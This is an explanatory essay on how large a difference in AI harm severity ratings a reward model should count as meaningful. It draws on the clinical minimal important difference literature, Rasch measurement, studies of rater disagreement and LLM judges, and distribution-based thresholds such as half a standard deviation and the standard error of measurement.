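# How large a difference in harm severity ratings a reward model should treat as meaningful

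## Harm ratings, reward models and the minimal important difference

A harm rating is a grade, on an ordered scale, for how harmful an AI system's response is. Developers collect these ratings from people or other AI models and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single numerical score. Developers then use these scores to train the AI system. The rating scales are short, so two responses often differ by only one or two grades, and developers have to decide how much that difference should count. Medical researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when clinical trials began to rely on patients' answers to questionnaires. Their work led to the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest difference in score that the relevant judges regard as important.

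Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilograms in two weeks. Two answers give the same crash diet, but only one tells the user to see a doctor first. On a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), a rater gives the answer with the warning a 2 and the answer without it a 3. These two ratings alone are not enough to determine what a reward model should learn from the gap. It could learn only that the warning makes the answer better, or also how much better if one grade has a known size. If the gap is just chance variation in how this rater scored that day, the model should learn very little from it.

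### How harm judgements reach a reward model

Raters can grade each response separately or compare responses with one another. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) analysed a dataset of separate grades, in which crowd raters scored AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 to 4, while trained raters with written guidelines marked the same items safe or unsafe. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a reasoning model assigns one of four levels, which combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides harm into minor, moderate and severe, based on its impact and on who would have to respond, from the individual up to national or international bodies. The scale in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) runs from −3 to 3, with a bare refusal at 0 and a refusal with a little reasoning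 at 1, so two responses can differ by one grade even when neither contains harmful content.

In a comparison, the rater sees several responses to the same prompt and judges which are more harmful. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) had large language models rank the outputs of small ones, and found that the large models agreed with each other but not with students or experts. Raters can also indicate the size of the difference, for example by marking one answer "slightly" or "much" less harmful than the other.

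Most reward models learn from pairs, whichever way the judgements came in. Separate grades turn into a pair easily enough: the response with the lower harm grade becomes the "chosen" one and the other becomes the "rejected" one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, sets out the usual method, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. The model assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of response A is e raised to the power of its reward r(A), the formula becomes

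P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change it. For a difference of 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.73.

To fit the rewards, a developer minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are poor. For one pair the plain loss is

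L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The table gives the probability and the loss for several reward gaps.

| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Preference probability | Plain loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This loss does not use the grades, so it treats the crash-diet answers, graded 2 and 3, the same as a pair graded 0 and 4. Lambert describes reducing each pair to chosen and rejected as the most common practice, even where raters have recorded how strongly they prefer one response. Some developers have included preference strength by adding a reward margin to the loss, which is an amount by which the better response's reward should exceed the worse one's, but this has not become standard.

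The size of the learned reward gap reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much more harmful the other is. If 100 raters compare the two diet answers and 73 prefer the one with the warning, the average loss is smallest at a gap of about 1. If all 100 prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if every rater thinks the difference is slight. In practice the gap stays finite, partly because developers usually train a reward model for a single pass over the data. But a reward model trained only on which answer won has no direct information about whether the difference was large enough to matter.

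### Where the minimal important difference came from

Clinical researchers could measure a change in a score without knowing what it meant to patients. A trial might show that a drug improves the average score on a breathlessness questionnaire by a few tenths of a point, and with enough patients even a very small improvement is statistically significant. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug still does not know if patients would notice. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* (Flood, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "minimal clinically important difference" to a 1987 paper by Gordon Guyatt and colleagues on how well questionnaires detect change.

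Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989) published the formal definition two years later in *Measurement of health status: Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference*. They defined it as "the smallest difference in score in the domain of interest" that patients perceive as beneficial and that would require a change in their treatment, side effects and cost permitting. To find its size, they compared changes in questionnaire scores with patients' global ratings of change, which are overall judgements of whether they had got better or worse, in three studies of breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function in people with chronic heart and lung disease. The smallest important difference was about 0.5 points per question on a seven-point scale.

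That figure is about 8 percent of the range of a seven-point scale. The same share of a 0 to 4 harm scale would be a third of a grade, but there is no good reason to apply the figure to harm ratings, because it describes what certain patients noticed about certain symptoms.

Later definitions were looser. In 1991 Jaeschke and colleagues proposed dropping "clinically" because they thought the patient's experience, rather than the clinician's, should decide what counts as important. *Unravelling the mystery of the ‘minimum important difference’ using practical outcome measures* presents the original definition alongside Holger Schünemann's, which covers differences that are "either beneficial or harmful" and allows "informed proxies" to judge on the patient's behalf. His definition fits harm ratings better than the 1989 wording, since the person who grades a response is seldom the person it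 would hurt. The article cautions that a proxy may be unable to rate something as private as a patient's breathlessness.

Flood and colleagues counted 39 different terms for such thresholds in 318 articles that derived them. Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal important change (MIC)*, reserve "change" for what happens within one person over time and "difference" for comparisons between people or groups. A reward model compares two responses to one prompt, so "difference" is the closer word.

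*Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference* (Ousmen, Touraine and colleagues, 2018), a review of cancer research, describes two families of methods for finding the threshold. Anchor-based methods relate scores to an outside judgement or event, the anchor, that shows whether a difference was important. Examples of anchors are the global rating of change in the 1989 work and a doctor's assessment of how well a patient can carry out daily activities. Distribution-based methods use only the scores and set the threshold at a fraction of the standard deviation, often one half, or at the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical size of the error in one score. Of the 46 studies in the review, 37 used both families, six used only anchor-based methods and three used only distribution-based methods.

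Distribution-based methods need no extra data, but they give the same threshold for improvement and deterioration. Ousmen and colleagues point out that studies often find a larger MID for deterioration. Anchors have practical problems too, since in 16 of the 43 studies that used them, the smallest anchor category had 20 or fewer patients.

In *Recommended methods for determining responsiveness and minimally important differences for patient-reported outcomes*, Revicki, Hays and colleagues (2008) advised researchers to rely mainly on anchors, and to use distribution-based methods to support an anchor-based estimate or to replace it when no anchor is available. They also recommended using several methods together, and warned that a questionnaire's MID can vary with the population and the context. For harm ratings, this implies that a good estimate for medical advice might not hold for questions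 about weapons.

### Real, important, and worth training on

The advice is to prefer anchors because a distribution-based threshold, which comes from the spread and error of the scores, can show whether a difference is larger than noise but not whether it matters. Terwee and colleagues therefore separate the minimal important change from the minimal detectable change, which is the smallest change that a researcher can distinguish from measurement error with a stated confidence. The equivalent for two scores is the smallest detectable difference. Researchers have often confused important change with detectable change. Of 50 studies that set out to estimate an important change for one widely used family of questionnaires, ten used distribution-based methods alone.

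The minimal detectable change can be smaller or larger than the minimal important difference. With a thousand ratings of each diet answer, we might establish beyond reasonable doubt that their averages are 2.40 and 2.45, a difference that is probably trivial. With a single rating of each, we might fail to detect a difference that every doctor would call serious. Turner, Schünemann and colleagues compared the two thresholds on two quality-of-life questionnaires and two physician-rated indices of disease activity, and their conclusion is the paper's title, *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*.

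Importance also depends on whether the comparison is between individuals or between group averages. Trigg and Bocell (2026), in *On the use of meaningful score regions to interpret treatment effects*, give an example in which a patient must improve by 5 points to benefit meaningfully. All hundred treated patients improve by 5 and every untreated patient by 0, so the average difference is 5. If ten of the treated patients improved by only 4, the average difference would drop to 4.9. That is below the threshold for an individual, but hardly anyone would say that the treatment had stopped mattering. The threshold for a difference between groups is therefore likely to be smaller than the threshold for one person.

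Trigg and Bocell apply the point to draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2023. The guidance suggests dividing a questionnaire's scores into regions such as "mild" and "moderate" and comparing a treatment's average effect with the width of the widest region. If a heart-failure questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 has four regions, the widest must span at least 25 points, and if it has five, at least 20. The labels of three drugs report effects of 9, 10 and 14 points on this questionnaire, all smaller than the widest region. A harm scale that describes each grade is also divided into regions. By the same reasoning, a developer comparing the average harm of two AI systems should not require a difference of a full grade. The comparison is different for a reward model, which learns from one pair of responses at a time.

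A developer needs separate answers on whether a difference is real, whether it is important, and what the training procedure should do with it. The clinical definition partly merges the last two, because Jaeschke and colleagues counted a difference as important if it called for a change in treatment. Importance and action are less closely linked for a reward model. Suppose that raters put the two diet answers in the right order only six times out of ten. One such judgement is weak evidence, but over many similar pairs the errors partly cancel, provided they do not all lean the same way, and the plain loss is then smallest at a reward gap of about 0.4 in the right direction. A difference too small to detect in a single pair can therefore still be useful in training. A difference that is both real and important may also deserve more weight than the plain loss gives it.

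### The missing threshold for harm ratings

Nobody appears to have published a minimal important difference for ratings of AI harm. Searches of PubMed, preprint archives and the wider web up to December 2026 found none. The clinical methods can still be used to calculate one, but applying them to safety data is new, and no published estimate supports the resulting numbers, including those in the worked example in later sections.

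Several studies come close to setting a minimal important difference for harm ratings. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated minimum detectable differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0 to 5 scale for benchmarks that use a language model as judge. The median of 60 published improvements was only 0.28 points. However, those scores measure the general quality of whole systems, and the analysis concerns noise, so it gives no threshold for important differences in harm. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much such judges' verdicts depend on prompt wording, treats differences below 0.02 in its own score as "not practically meaningful". The researchers declared that figure after seeing the first judge's results and did not derive it from an anchor.

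*EmoAgent* (2025) uses a true clinical threshold, the published minimum important difference for a standard depression questionnaire (the PHQ-9). It scored simulated patients on the questionnaire before and after they talked to chatbot characters. The threshold applies to changes in a patient's depression, so it cannot show whether a response with a harm grade of 3 is importantly worse than one with a grade of 2.

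*Is a Mean Difference of 0.46 Relevant?* (2023) estimated a threshold of this kind outside medicine. It put the smallest difference in ratings of website appearance that users notice at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Its author warns that this may be an overestimate and that smaller differences are not necessarily irrelevant.

The closest work on harm itself is by Mishra and colleagues, whose data contain most of what an anchor-based estimate would need. The data include grades from 0 to 4 and, for the same items, separate verdicts of safe or unsafe from trained raters. They used the verdicts to test whether, for different groups of raters, items with higher grades were more likely to be unsafe. They did not ask how large a difference in grade must be to matter.

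## What a one-step difference between harm ratings contains

A one-grade difference between two harm ratings can come from a true difference in harm, one rater being stricter than the other (tending to give higher harm grades), random error, or uneven distances between the grades. These usually occur together, and you cannot tell from two ratings alone how much each contributes.

The two crash-diet answers got grades of 2 with the warning and 3 without it. If the answer without the warning really is more harmful, people who grade both will on average rate it higher, and will do so again if they repeat the task a month later.

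Rater strictness matters when different people grade the two answers. Suppose Ana gives the answer with the warning a 2 and Ben gives the answer without it a 3. If Ana would have given both answers a 2 and Ben would have given both a 3, the gap comes from the raters, not the answers. When one person grades both, a constant tendency to grade high or low cancels out, but random error remains. Ana might give the same answer a 2 on Monday and a 3 on Friday, perhaps because on Friday she had just graded something much milder.

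Uneven grades are harder to notice, because they can distort a gap even when all raters agree. A scale might change grades at 10, 20, 50 and 90 on a perfect measure of harm that runs from 0 to 100. Answers at 19 and 21 would then get a 1 and a 2 although they are almost equally harmful, while answers at 21 and 49 would both get a 2. The steps between grades would also differ in size, with 20 points between the middles of grades 1 and 2 and 35 points between the middles of grades 2 and 3.

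### How human raters disagree

For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix collected 82,256 harm ratings of responses from eight models that accept images as well as text. They sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors. Seventeen annotators rated the first batch of responses and twelve rated the second, on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The annotators did not know which model had written a response. Each response received about 16 ratings in the first batch and 12 in the second.

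When annotators disagreed, they mostly differed by one grade, most often between 1 and 2. Gaps as wide as 1 to 5 almost never occurred. Two annotators who read the same response gave it the same grade 46 percent of the time for Pixtral 12B, the model with the least agreement, and 79 percent of the time for GPT-4o, the model with the most. Grade 1 covered both flat refusals, which made up 20 percent of all ratings, and other harmless answers, which made up 47 percent, so two responses with the same grade could be quite different.

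Ford and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It ranged from 0.28 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.94 for GPT-4o. Alpha can be low even when raters differ little. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, 89 percent of the ratings were 1s, which left little variation for raters to agree about, and most disagreements were by a single grade. Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by lopsided ratings, was 0.96 for the same data. A reliability figure for harm ratings therefore depends heavily on the mix of responses and the choice of coefficient.

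A statistical model with separate terms for prompts and annotators put the variance between prompts at 2.32 and the variance between annotators at 0.36. Both figures are rough because the fitting procedure did not fully converge. The annotator variance implies that two annotators picked at random typically differ in strictness by about 0.7 on the model's log-odds scale, which gives the stricter one roughly twice the odds of giving a rating above any particular grade. Annotators vary much less than prompts do, but enough to produce many one-step gaps.

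Strictness varied more in a smaller study of disability-related harm. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) had four people rate 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The raters had experience of AI testing or accessibility work, and lived experience of disability among them. Their median grades ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the twelve categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. So two raters could differ by two grades on a typical prompt and still agree about which kinds of prompt were worse.

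Agreement on individual prompts was lower, with an alpha of 0.63, as expected, because averaging the ten or more prompts in each category partly cancels out errors. The raters also judged three aspects of severity as mild, moderate or severe: how quickly someone should respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. Alpha for these was between 0.43 and 0.56, so even a three-grade scale did not produce close agreement. Kim and colleagues add that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that person's own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with a rank correlation of 0.99.

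The grades in both studies described harm alone, but *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) used four grades that mix harm with certainty: "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". Six university students applied them to users' prompts for a dataset called AIMS. The researchers deliberately picked difficult prompts, to which a set of automatic classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

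Two or more students graded each of 225 of these prompts, giving 945 pairs of ratings. Both students chose "completely harmful" in 24 percent of pairs and "completely safe" in 16 percent, and most disagreements were by one grade. The researchers then reduced the scale to safe or harmful and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If half the prompts were harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean two students gave the same verdict about 78 percent of the time.

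Ferrao and colleagues describe the disagreements as mostly local and not across the boundary between safe and harmful. But a step from "uncertain safe" to "uncertain harmful" is local and also crosses that boundary, and the kappa suggests that around a fifth of pairs ended up on opposite sides of it. A step from "completely safe" to "uncertain safe" may mean only that the student was less sure. A one-grade difference on this scale can therefore mean different things, even before accounting for rating error.

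### Separating the parts with Rasch measurement

Researchers can estimate strictness and harm separately if many raters grade overlapping sets of items. One way to do this is Rasch measurement, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and places items, raters and the boundaries between grades on a single scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech, with raters answering several questions about each social media comment. Their model is

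log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

where

- θ is how hateful the comment is;
- δ is the difficulty of the question (a comment has to be more hateful before raters say that it calls for genocide than before they say that it is disrespectful);
- α is the rater's reluctance to give high grades;
- τ(k) is the threshold between grade k − 1 and grade k.

All four are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. Researchers call α "severity", in the sense of a severe examiner who gives low marks. A rater with high severity therefore gives low harm ratings, which makes them lenient about harm.

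The model also works for a single question about harm, with δ set to zero. Suppose the thresholds between the grades 0 to 4 are −2, −1, 0 and 3. The diet answer has a θ of 0.5 without the warning and −0.5 with it. Ben's reluctance is 0 and Ana's is 1. The table shows the chance of each grade, in percent, that the model predicts from these invented numbers.

| Rater and answer | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
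|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, without warning | 1 | 7 | 33 | 54 | 4 |
| Ben, with warning | 6 | 26 | 42 | 26 | 1 |
| Ana, without warning | 6 | 26 | 42 | 26 | 1 |
| Ana, with warning | 26 | 43 | 26 | 6 | 0 |

Ben's most likely grades are 3 for the worse answer and 2 for the milder one, and that gap reflects a true difference between the answers. But Ana's grades for the worse answer have the same distribution as Ben's for the milder one, so if Ben gives the worse answer a 3 and someone else gives an answer a 2, the 2 could mean a milder answer or a more lenient rater. If Ana graded only answers with warnings and Ben graded only answers without them, no one could tell the two explanations apart by analyzing the grades.

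Random error is large in this example too. If Ben grades both answers once, he puts them in the right order 55 percent of the time, gives them the same grade 30 percent and reverses them 15 percent. The thresholds are also unevenly spaced. For Ben, grade 2 is the most likely grade only for answers between −1 and 0 logits. Grade 3 is the most likely from 0 to 3, so two answers almost three logits apart could both get a 3.

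Analysts in this tradition take a poor fit between the ratings and the model as a sign of a problem with a question, a rater or the scale, and do not adjust the model. One common sign of such a problem is a disordered threshold, where the threshold for a grade lies below that for the grade before it. The lower of the two grades is then never the most likely rating at any level of harm, and a step into or out of it is not a usable unit.

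Human ratings can support fewer steps than the scale offers. Sachdeva and Boudol worked with a published collection of 50,070 comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. Nine of the questions offered five grades. To get a well-behaved scale, analysts merged grades on seven of those nine. For status, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they kept only two grades, because the ratings supported only a yes or a no.

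Sachdeva and Boudol then had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the same questions. All nine gave hateful grades more readily than the median human rater. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (correlation 0.52). The difference from human raters also depended on the question. The models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech overall, but less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

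The models ranked the comments in much the same order as the human raters did. The rank correlation was 0.92 between the comments' scores on a scale built from the models' ratings alone and their scores on one built from human ratings. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. The models' thresholds for these three questions were also largely out of order, even though alpha among the models was 0.76 for the violence question. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that the grades work as steps.

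A model's strictness could also vary with the order of the questions and the group a comment targeted. Reversing the order made four of the nine models significantly less ready to grade comments as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a grade fell by almost half. The targeted group made a significant difference in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most of them flagged comments about gay people less readily.

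A rater's constant strictness cancels out when the same rater grades both items, but strictness that varies by subject cancels out only if both items have the same subject. Two responses to one prompt usually do, so a reward model trained on such pairs is partly protected. Grades for responses to different prompts lack this protection. The study covers mostly English comments written by people, so these effects may differ in size for chatbot responses.

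### Language models as judges

A language model judge's accuracy about the size of a gap matters as well as its accuracy about the direction, and the length of the scale could affect both. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came equally from six benchmarks, including ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for testing hate speech detection.

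They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. It is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and it falls if one set is consistently higher, even if both put the items in the same order.

| Scale | Reliability of the human panel's average | Reliability of the models' average | Agreement between the averages, all items | Agreement between the averages, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
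| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

The models' reliability hardly changed with the scale. Their ratings were closest to those of the human raters on the 0 to 5 scale and furthest from them on the 0 to 10 scale, though on ToxiGen, with only 25 items, the differences may well be due to chance. Raters could give fractions such as 3.7 on every scale, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers but not how many grades were available, and it can't be used to decide whether a harm scale should have four grades or seven.

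The remaining disagreement is more relevant to a one-step gap. On ToxiGen, with the 0 to 5 scale, the average rating from six models differed from the average of twelve people by 0.65 points, or 13 percent of the range. The gap is more than half a step even with this averaging, and single judges did worse than the panel. Across all items on the same scale, agreement with the human average ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.60 for Mistral 7B.

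A small study from outside safety shows that a judge can rank two items correctly but badly misjudge the size of the gap between them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026), a language model rewrote hard-to-read code that software had reconstructed from finished programs. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the original and rewritten versions for usefulness from 1 to 5. One human volunteer rated 20 of the same pairs without knowing the study's hypotheses.

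The judge's scores and the volunteer's had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the rewritten version. The volunteer gave the originals an average of 3.00 and the rewritten versions 4.25, a gap of 1.25. The judge gave them 1.30 and 4.75, a gap of 3.45, which is 2.8 times as large. Most of the difference between the two gaps came from the originals, which the judge scored 1.70 lower than the volunteer did.

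The figure of 2.8 is for overall usefulness and is the largest of the four that Asjad reports. The judge's gap was 2.3 times the volunteer's for the clarity of the code's structure, 1.4 times for variable names, and only 1.1 times for comments. The volunteer had no experience of this kind of work, so the judge may have been closer to the truth. Still, a judge could inflate gaps between harm grades in the same way, and a check on rankings alone would miss it. A minimal important difference estimated from human ratings would need to be corrected before a developer applied it to such a judge's scores.

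### Responsiveness to severity

Rasch measurement assumes that all raters perceive harm on one common scale and differ only in strictness. Mishra and colleagues object that such models reduce differences in outlook between groups to "misfit or residual error". Their proposed method for checking whether a rater's grades follow the severity of harm needs no common scale and is based on two properties.

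One property is ordering, which means that if a rater grades one item higher than another, the higher-graded item should be more likely to exceed any given level of severity. The other is discrimination, which means that items above a given level of severity should be more likely to get high grades than items below it. Nobody can observe true severity directly, so Mishra and colleagues use a verdict of safe or unsafe as a stand-in. The verdict can come from the trained raters or from the other crowd raters, whose grades they split into two classes at each point on the scale in turn.

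Suppose a rater has graded 500 items, 100 at each grade, and trained raters have marked some of them unsafe.

| Grade | Items | Unsafe items | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

The measure of ordering, monotonic precision area, adds up the rises in the last column. For each grade s it calculates

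Y(s) = Σ [share(s) − highest share among grades 0 to i], summed over i from 0 to s − 1.

A grade with a smaller unsafe share than a lower grade therefore loses points. The values for grades 1 to 4 are 0.2, 0.2, 1.1 and 2.3, which add up to 3.8. The maximum on a five-grade scale is 6, so this rater's score is 0.63. A developer learns nothing from a step from 1 to 2 about whether this rater's items are unsafe, but the share of unsafe items doubles from grade 2 to grade 3.

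Weighted recall area measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher grade than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.74 in this example. The researchers combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For this rater, it is 0.68.

The two measures detect different faults. When Mishra and colleagues shifted some of the raters' grades downwards in simulations, discrimination fell but ordering hardly changed. The reverse happened when simulated raters gave 0 to most items and chose randomly among the higher grades for the severe ones. Common statistics such as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, tracked discrimination but did not detect the loss of ordering. A developer who checks raters only with a rank correlation could therefore overlook those whose individual steps carry little information.

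The dataset of AI-generated images groups its crowd raters by gender, ethnicity and age. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest ordering scores when measured against the trained raters' verdicts, although they distinguished safe from unsafe items about as well as the other groups. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe items did not rise consistently between grades 1 and 3. For sexual content, ordering scores ranged from 0.34 among Latinx raters to 0.45 among White raters, and for violent content no ethnic group scored above 0.31. The crowd as a whole responded less to the severity of bias than to that of sexual or violent content.

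Groups of Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures when other crowd raters supplied the verdicts, but not when the trained raters did. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgement did. Because scores depend partly on whose judgement is the standard, a low score does not show that a rater is careless.

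In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments with toxicity grades from 0 to 4, raters can be compared only with other crowd raters. Groups of LGBTQ+ raters and groups of raters for whom religion was important had lower scores for ordering. Groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores. The comments came from websites where people of that age are especially active, so they may have understood the slang better.

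### Error or a difference in values

Disagreement between two raters is error when it comes from one of them misreading the answer, but not when it comes from their holding different views of what is harmful.

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in their data is about values. Two raters judged each of 525 model responses as harmful or safe and disagreed on 27 percent. Kappa was only 0.09 for responses that might express pity and 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant). It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. All the raters used the same instructions, so the researchers think vague wording cannot explain the pattern, and they point out that disabled people themselves dispute what counts as pity or erasure. The argument is plausible, but the kappas for pity and erasure are unreliable because they come from only 33 and 30 responses.

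Ford and colleagues also prefer an explanation other than error. They think some models write inherently ambiguous responses, because most disagreements were by one grade and agreement varied from model to model. But random error fits this pattern too. It produces mostly one-step disagreements, as Ben's grades in the example above show, and it causes more disagreement when a response lies close to the boundary between two grades.

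Repeat ratings are a better test, because a person who rates an answer 2 and later rates the same answer 3 has probably not changed their values in between. Asjad's volunteer rated four pairs twice and gave the same score only 25 percent of the time, with an average difference of 0.94 points. This is very little evidence, and the subject was code, but a difference of almost a full point shows that some one-step gaps can come from a single rater's inconsistency.

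Demographic differences in values also seem unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. In the image dataset, Mishra and colleagues report an agreement of 0.27 among White raters and 0.25 between White raters and everyone else. For Black raters, the figures were 0.26 and 0.23. Raters agreed only slightly more with members of their own group than with others, so most of the disagreement lay within groups. It could still reflect personal values unrelated to age, gender or ethnicity, but without repeat ratings, we can't distinguish these from error.

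Averaging works well if the disagreement is error. Even labels on which people often disagree can then be useful. Ferrao and colleagues found some evidence of this when they replaced the original labels of their difficult prompts with their students' labels. A classifier's average score on other safety data rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. If the disagreement is about values, averaging can give a rating that nobody holds. For example, if half the raters give a diet answer a 2 because adults may take risks with their own health, and the other half give it a 4 because people with eating disorders will read it, the average is 3.

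The raters' different starting points do not matter for a reward model if both halves think the warning makes the answer one grade less harmful, because they agree about the gap. Such agreement seems common, given how closely the four raters in the disability study agreed on the order of the categories. The problem is more serious when raters' values change the order of two answers, and more ratings will not resolve it. For example, one disabled reader may find a sympathetic reply kind and another may find it demeaning.

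Developers who count every disagreement between raters as error will overestimate the standard error of measurement and may dismiss real differences between responses as noise. But if they treat all disagreement as a difference in values, they will train the model on raters' slips of attention. They could estimate the error alone by having the same people grade a sample of responses twice, some weeks apart.

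## How large a difference must be to exceed rating error

Some distribution-based methods need only the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the ratings are. Others also need the reliability, the share of the variance that reflects true differences between responses. The methods give very different answers for the same data, as an invented example shows.

Raters grade chatbot responses for harm from 0 to 4, and the grades have an SD of 1.2. A single rater's reliability is 0.55, in the middle of the range of agreement that studies of safety data report. Errors are independent across ratings. The variance of the grades is 1.2², or 1.44, of which true differences in harm account for 55 percent (0.79) and error for the rest (0.65).

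| Method | Calculation | Threshold in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect size | 0.2 × SD | 0.24 |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.5 × SD | 0.60 |
| One standard error of measurement (SEM) | SD × √(1 − reliability) | 0.80 |
| Large effect size | 0.8 × SD | 0.96 |
| Smallest detectable difference, one rater per response | 1.96 × √2 × SEM | 2.23 |

A gap of one grade therefore counts as large by one method and as indistinguishable from error by another.

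### Effect size and half a standard deviation

An effect size is a difference divided by an SD. Clinical researchers usually divide the average change in a group of patients by the SD of their scores before treatment. Dividing by the SD of the changes instead gives the standardised response mean. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, treating 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A one-grade gap in the example has an effect size of 1 / 1.2, or 0.83. This is large compared with the usual spread of the grades, but people may not consider it a large difference in harm.

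Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind, that the minimal important difference is about half an SD. They found 38 studies that had estimated this difference and converted the estimates to effect sizes. Most were close to half an SD, and the average was 0.495. The number of answer options on the questionnaire did not affect the estimates. The rule is easy to use and still popular. Of the 40 cancer studies using distribution-based methods that Ousmen and colleagues reviewed, 36 reported half an SD.

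Farivar, Liu and Hays (2004), in *Half standard deviation estimate of the minimally important difference in HRQOL scores?*, recalculated the effect sizes from the same literature. Their median was 0.42, close to a half, but the averages for individual questionnaires ranged from 0.11 to 2.31. The top figure is doubtful because the original study had not reported an SD, so they used one from elsewhere. Even without that figure, the averages vary too much to support a universal constant. In one trial of 693 people with rheumatoid arthritis, changes that counted as minimal had effect sizes from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the aspect of health and on who or what judged the change.

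They also questioned what some of the studies had measured. Two had only converted an earlier figure into SDs, without estimating a minimal important difference. Ten others had used changes that were not clearly minimal, such as those of AIDS patients who felt "better" or "much better", and including larger changes raises the estimate. Half an SD is therefore a rough summary of certain clinical findings, and nobody has shown that it holds for harm ratings.

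Norman and colleagues explained their result by citing evidence that people can distinguish only about seven levels of a stimulus, a limit that corresponds to roughly half an SD. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (2006), de Vet, Terwee and colleagues reply that, if this explanation is right, half an SD is the smallest change people can notice, which may be smaller than the smallest change they care about.

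### One standard error of measurement

The SEM depends on reliability as well as spread:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 1.2 × √0.45 = 0.80.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between a single rating and the response's true score, which is the average grade it would get from an unlimited number of such raters. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of ratings fall within one SEM, here 0.80, of the true score. The SEM equals half an SD when the reliability is 0.75, so the half-SD and one-SEM rules often agree for good questionnaires. At a reliability of 0.55, the SEM is a third larger than half an SD.

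Some researchers have used one SEM as the minimal important change. De Vet and colleagues describe a comparison by Kathleen Wyrwich in which this worked for one set of studies, on chronic heart and lung disease. In another set, on back, neck and leg problems, the important change was 2.3 to 2.6 times the SEM. Most of those studies counted only a more substantial improvement as important. In the running example, those multiples would raise the threshold from 0.80 grades to about 2 for the same ratings.

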